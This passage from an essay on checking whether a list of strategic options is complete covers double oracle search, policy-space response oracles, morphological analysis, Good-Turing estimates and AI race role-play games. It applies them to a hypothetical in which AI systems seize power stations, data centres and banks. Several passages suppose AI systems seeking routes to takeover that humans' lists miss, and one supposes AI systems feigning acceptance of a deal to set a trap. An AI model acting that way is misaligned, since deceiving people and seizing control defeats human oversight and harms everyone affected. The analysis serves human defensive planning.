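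The analyst should write down the definitions, values and advice before hearing any proposals, since it is easy to stretch a category afterwards. It also helps to value the critic's example separately, because people tend to give a whole category a higher estimate once its parts are spelled out.

A single proposal that fits nowhere on a list shows that the list has a gap, but a run of proposals that all fit is much weaker evidence that the list is complete. If one in seven of the critics' proposals would fall outside the list, 20 in a row would all fit only about 5% of the time. Twenty proposals that fit are therefore decent evidence that fewer than one in seven proposals of this sort would fall outside the list, but they are no evidence about options that would never occur to these critics.

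### Searching for a better reply

Game theorists have a more systematic way to look for missing strategies. In 2003, McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, studied a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent places hidden sensors to detect it. Listing every path and every placement would have taken too much time and memory, so they started with short lists and let them grow. Their "double oracle" method works as follows:

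1. Start with one path for the robot and one sensor placement for the opponent.
2. Solve the game as if these lists were complete. The solution gives each side a strategy, which may be a random mixture of listed ones.
3. For each side, search the full set for the best response to the other side's strategy. (An "oracle" is a procedure that finds this response.)
4. Add both responses to the lists and solve again. Stop when both are already listed.

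When the search stops, neither side can gain by switching to any strategy in the full set. The solution is therefore an equilibrium of the full game, even if most strategies were never added to the list. In one test with 328 possible sensor placements, the method stopped after 47 rounds and took 8.4 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took 104.2 seconds.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the method. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If both players list only rock and paper, paper is better whatever the other player does, so the solution is for both to choose paper. A search through all three moves finds that scissors beats paper, and both players add it to their lists. The new solution is to play each move a third of the time. Every reply to that mixture earns 0 on average, so neither player can gain by switching and the search stops.

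This result holds only for the moves that the search covered. Children in France and Germany play a version with a fourth move, the well. Rock and scissors fall into it and lose, while paper covers it and wins. Against someone who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, the well earns 1/3 per round on average. Adding the well also makes rock a losing choice, because the solution to the larger game mixes paper, scissors and well equally, and rock loses 1/3 per round on average against that mixture.

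The robot's full set of paths also has a gap. McMahan and colleagues assume that the robot cannot detect the sensors. If it could, they say, their method would produce inferior plans, because the method could not plan for the robot to check whether a path was being watched before taking it. A search through every fixed path cannot find this kind of plan, which is like using the saucer in Savage's example of the cook.

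A list with a gap may still be nearly good enough. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called population exploitability. In a symmetric game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is the most that an opponent with access to every strategy could win, on average, against the safest mixture of strategies on the list. For a player who knows only rock and paper, the safest mixture is two thirds paper and one third rock, and an opponent who also has scissors can win an average of 1/3 of a point per round against it. If the player knows rock, paper and scissors but the opponent also has the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper, the figure falls to 1/9, though only someone who knows about the well can calculate it.

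### When the search is imperfect

Nobody can write down every strategy in a conflict between humans and AI systems, or calculate an exact best response. Policy-space response oracles, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the exact calculation with training. A program plays simulated games against the current mixture of strategies and learns by trial and error until it has a good reply. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that algorithms inspired by this approach have beaten human experts at the video game StarCraft.

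The trained reply may not be the best one, so its gain is only a lower bound on what a player could gain. If the search finds no better reply, researchers call the result a resource-bounded equilibrium. Bighashdel and colleagues interpret this as "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (a Nash equilibrium, the kind used throughout this discussion). *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) likewise distinguishes a confirmed solution, for which the analyst has evaluated every possible switch to another strategy, from a candidate that has merely survived so far, which is the most that advice about takeover can be.

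An analyst adding to a list also can't easily tell whether it is nearly complete. Wellman and colleagues describe a game with four strategies in which an analyst adds them one at a time. From the solution on the first list, a player could gain 3 by switching to an unlisted strategy. That gain rises to 4 on the second list and 5 on the third, then drops to 0 on the fourth. Someone who stopped at the third list would have been further from an equilibrium than at the start. The double oracle method avoids the problem here, because the best response to strategy 1 is strategy 4, which completes the solution at once.

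It doesn't always do so well. Zhang and colleagues consider rules that use only the payoffs on the current list to decide which mixture to search against. They prove that for any such rule, there is a game in which it either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In a game with 100 strategies whose equilibrium uses three, that could mean 99 additions when five would have been enough. But choosing those five requires payoffs from the full game, which the analyst doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues' own method tries several mixtures, finds a reply to each, and keeps the reply that leaves the list least exploitable.

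For takeover, the worst problem is that a search for better replies can miss a peaceful outcome. The proof by McMahan and colleagues covers zero-sum games, where the two sides' interests are completely opposed, but humans and AI systems can both lose from war and both gain from trade. In the earlier game with trade, an analyst who listed only attacking and ignoring would find that mutual attack is the solution. Trade is a poor reply to an attacker, so the search would stop without adding it, even though both sides would do best by trading.

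A search for better replies to an attacker would have found guarded trade, which works better than attacking back. Bighashdel and colleagues warn that, outside two-player zero-sum games, a search may settle on one equilibrium without exploring enough of the others. An analyst looking for a way to avoid war should therefore also search for pairs of strategies that would make both sides better off if adopted together, and that neither side would then want to abandon.

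### Combining features

Another way to search is to break responses into features and recombine them. The analyst chooses the features that distinguish one response from another, lists the possible values of each, and forms every combination. The earlier crisis scenarios, built from three two-pole axes, are a small example. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed this method, called morphological analysis, at Caltech in the late 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) surveys its uses since then, from engineering design to policy analysis, with examples from about 80 articles.

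For the takeover case, the table might look like this:

| Who acts | What they do | Towards whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Fight | All the AI systems | At once |
| Several states together | Bargain | Some of the AI systems | After gathering information |
| AI companies | Withdraw | | |

These values give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. Six of them involve bargaining with only some of the AI systems, so an analyst who filled in this table would have found the separate deal without a critic's help.

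The analyst next strikes out combinations that make no sense. This is done by checking values two at a time, because one incompatible pair rules out every combination that contains it. Six features with five values each produce 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, says that this check can shrink a typical table by 90% or even 99%, which would leave about 1,560 or 156 combinations here.

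Ritchey allows analysts to strike out a pair of values if they contradict each other, if the pair is highly implausible in practice, or if it conflicts with a norm. He advises care with exclusions based on norms and wants analysts to label them clearly. In the takeover table, an analyst might decide that withdrawing from only some of the AI systems is meaningless, which removes six combinations, and that AI companies cannot fight a war, which removes another four and leaves 26. But a company can cut the power to its own data centres, which may be one of the most effective ways to fight. Judgements of plausibility are risky for takeover because they rest on experience of human conflicts, and a quick judgement could easily remove an unusual option. The analyst should record each exclusion and the reason for it.

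Morphological analysis can find unnoticed combinations, but only of features someone has already thought of. None of the table's four original columns records whether humans act openly or in secret, even though the separate deal depended on secrecy. Adding that column would double the number of combinations to 72. A value missing from a column causes the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, the table has no combination in which humans try to persuade the AI systems to stop.

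### Estimating what nobody has named

Statisticians can sometimes use how often items repeat in a collection to estimate how much the collection is missing. I. J. Good published the best-known method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose an analyst collects 60 mentions of options from independent lists, and 12 options appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next mention will be of a new option is 12/60, or 0.2.

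If we remove one of the 60 mentions at random, there is a 12-in-60 chance that it was the only mention of its option, so that someone who had seen just the other 59 would find it new. The next mention has nearly the same chance of naming a new option.

The estimate measures how often new options will turn up, not how many there are or how good they are. A chance of 0.2 could come from a single popular option that the lists missed or from hundreds of obscure ones. The result also depends on how the analyst groups the options. Counting partial matches, the six published lists compared earlier contain 31 entries under ten kinds of response. Only two kinds, human enhancement and a legal and economic place for AI systems, appear once, so the formula gives 2/31, or about 6%. If the analyst treated all 31 entries as different, the formula would give 100%.

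The 6% is also too low because some of the authors copied one another. Suppose one analyst names 15 options and three others copy the list. There are now 60 mentions and no option appears only once, so the formula gives a 0% chance of anything new. Without the copies, which add no information, there are 15 mentions, each of a different option, and the formula gives 100%.

Even with independent lists, the method assumes that the next option comes from the same source as the earlier ones. This assumption is reasonable for predicting what the next policy report will propose. But an AI trying to take over would look for routes the lists omit, so it might well use one even if the formula gives a 1% chance of a new option.

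### Letting people play it out

In a role-playing exercise, people play opposing sides and look for moves that hurt their opponents. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that three facilitators ran between 2020 and 2024. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. During a turn, each team describes two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among technologies. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

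Players write their own actions, so they can come up with moves that are missing from published lists. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from building the most advanced AI. An analyst who watched those games would have had reason to add sabotage to the 2024 list that omitted it.

Theft was even more common. Players often stole research secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. The published lists contain ten kinds of response, and stealing a rival's AI isn't one of them. If someone filed it under competing, an estimate of the value of competing would be wrong for theft, because theft may let a country catch up without the researchers and chips it would otherwise need.

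Players on government teams in the games also often struggled to think of inventive policies and mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared, even though at least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge. The rules probably contributed to the late reactions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early.

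In the role-playing games, no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. These games show what people choose under the rules, so an option that nobody chooses may still be available and good. The facilitators report that games often ended better when players paused development at an earlier stage.

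The most important exclusion for a study of takeover is the AI itself. None of the four teams plays the AI systems, and a dice roll decides whether a newly deployed AI is safe, so the game can't show what a hostile AI would do or what bargain humans might strike with it. Small countries and start-ups have no team either. In early trials, actors without advanced AI research had little effect on the outcome, but those trials used the same small circle of designers. The limit of two policy actions per turn rules out any plan that needs five measures at once, and players can invent only what is on a fixed "technology tree".

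Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and only 17 of the 43 games had completed record forms. Most players came from Europe and North America, often from groups already interested in AI risk. A game meant to test responses to takeover would need a team for the AI systems, preferably with more time and better information than the human teams, since a real AI might have both.

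### What to report with a list

An analyst who can't prove a list complete can still tell readers how the list was made and what would overturn the advice. In the takeover example, the analyst would recommend the separate deal after hearing the critic's proposal. The report could include the following passage, which describes an invented search.

| What to report | In the example |
|---|---|
| Scope | What national governments could do in the first month after AI systems seize power stations, data centres and banks |
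| Source of the list | Ideas from three analysts and six published lists, some of whose authors had read each other |
| Search made | 20 proposals from outside critics; 36 combinations of features, with reasons for striking out 10; two days of role-play with a team for the AI systems |
| Best rejected candidate | Resisting alone, worth 0.4 |
| Value an unlisted option would need | More than 0.472 |

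Readers can judge how robust the recommendation is by comparing it with the best rejected candidate. For example, resisting alone would be better than the separate deal if the new allies raised the chance of winning to less than two thirds, instead of 80%.

A reader can use the last row to check whether a new plan would change the advice. Suppose a plan would give humans 0.6 if it worked and leave them with an ordinary war, worth 0.4, if it failed. It would need more than a 36% chance of working to change the advice.

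The analyst should make the same calculation for moves the AI side might have that are missing from the list. For instance, AI systems might pretend to accept the private offer and use it to set a trap that leaves humans with nothing. If the chance of such a trap is above about 15%, humans would do better to resist alone.
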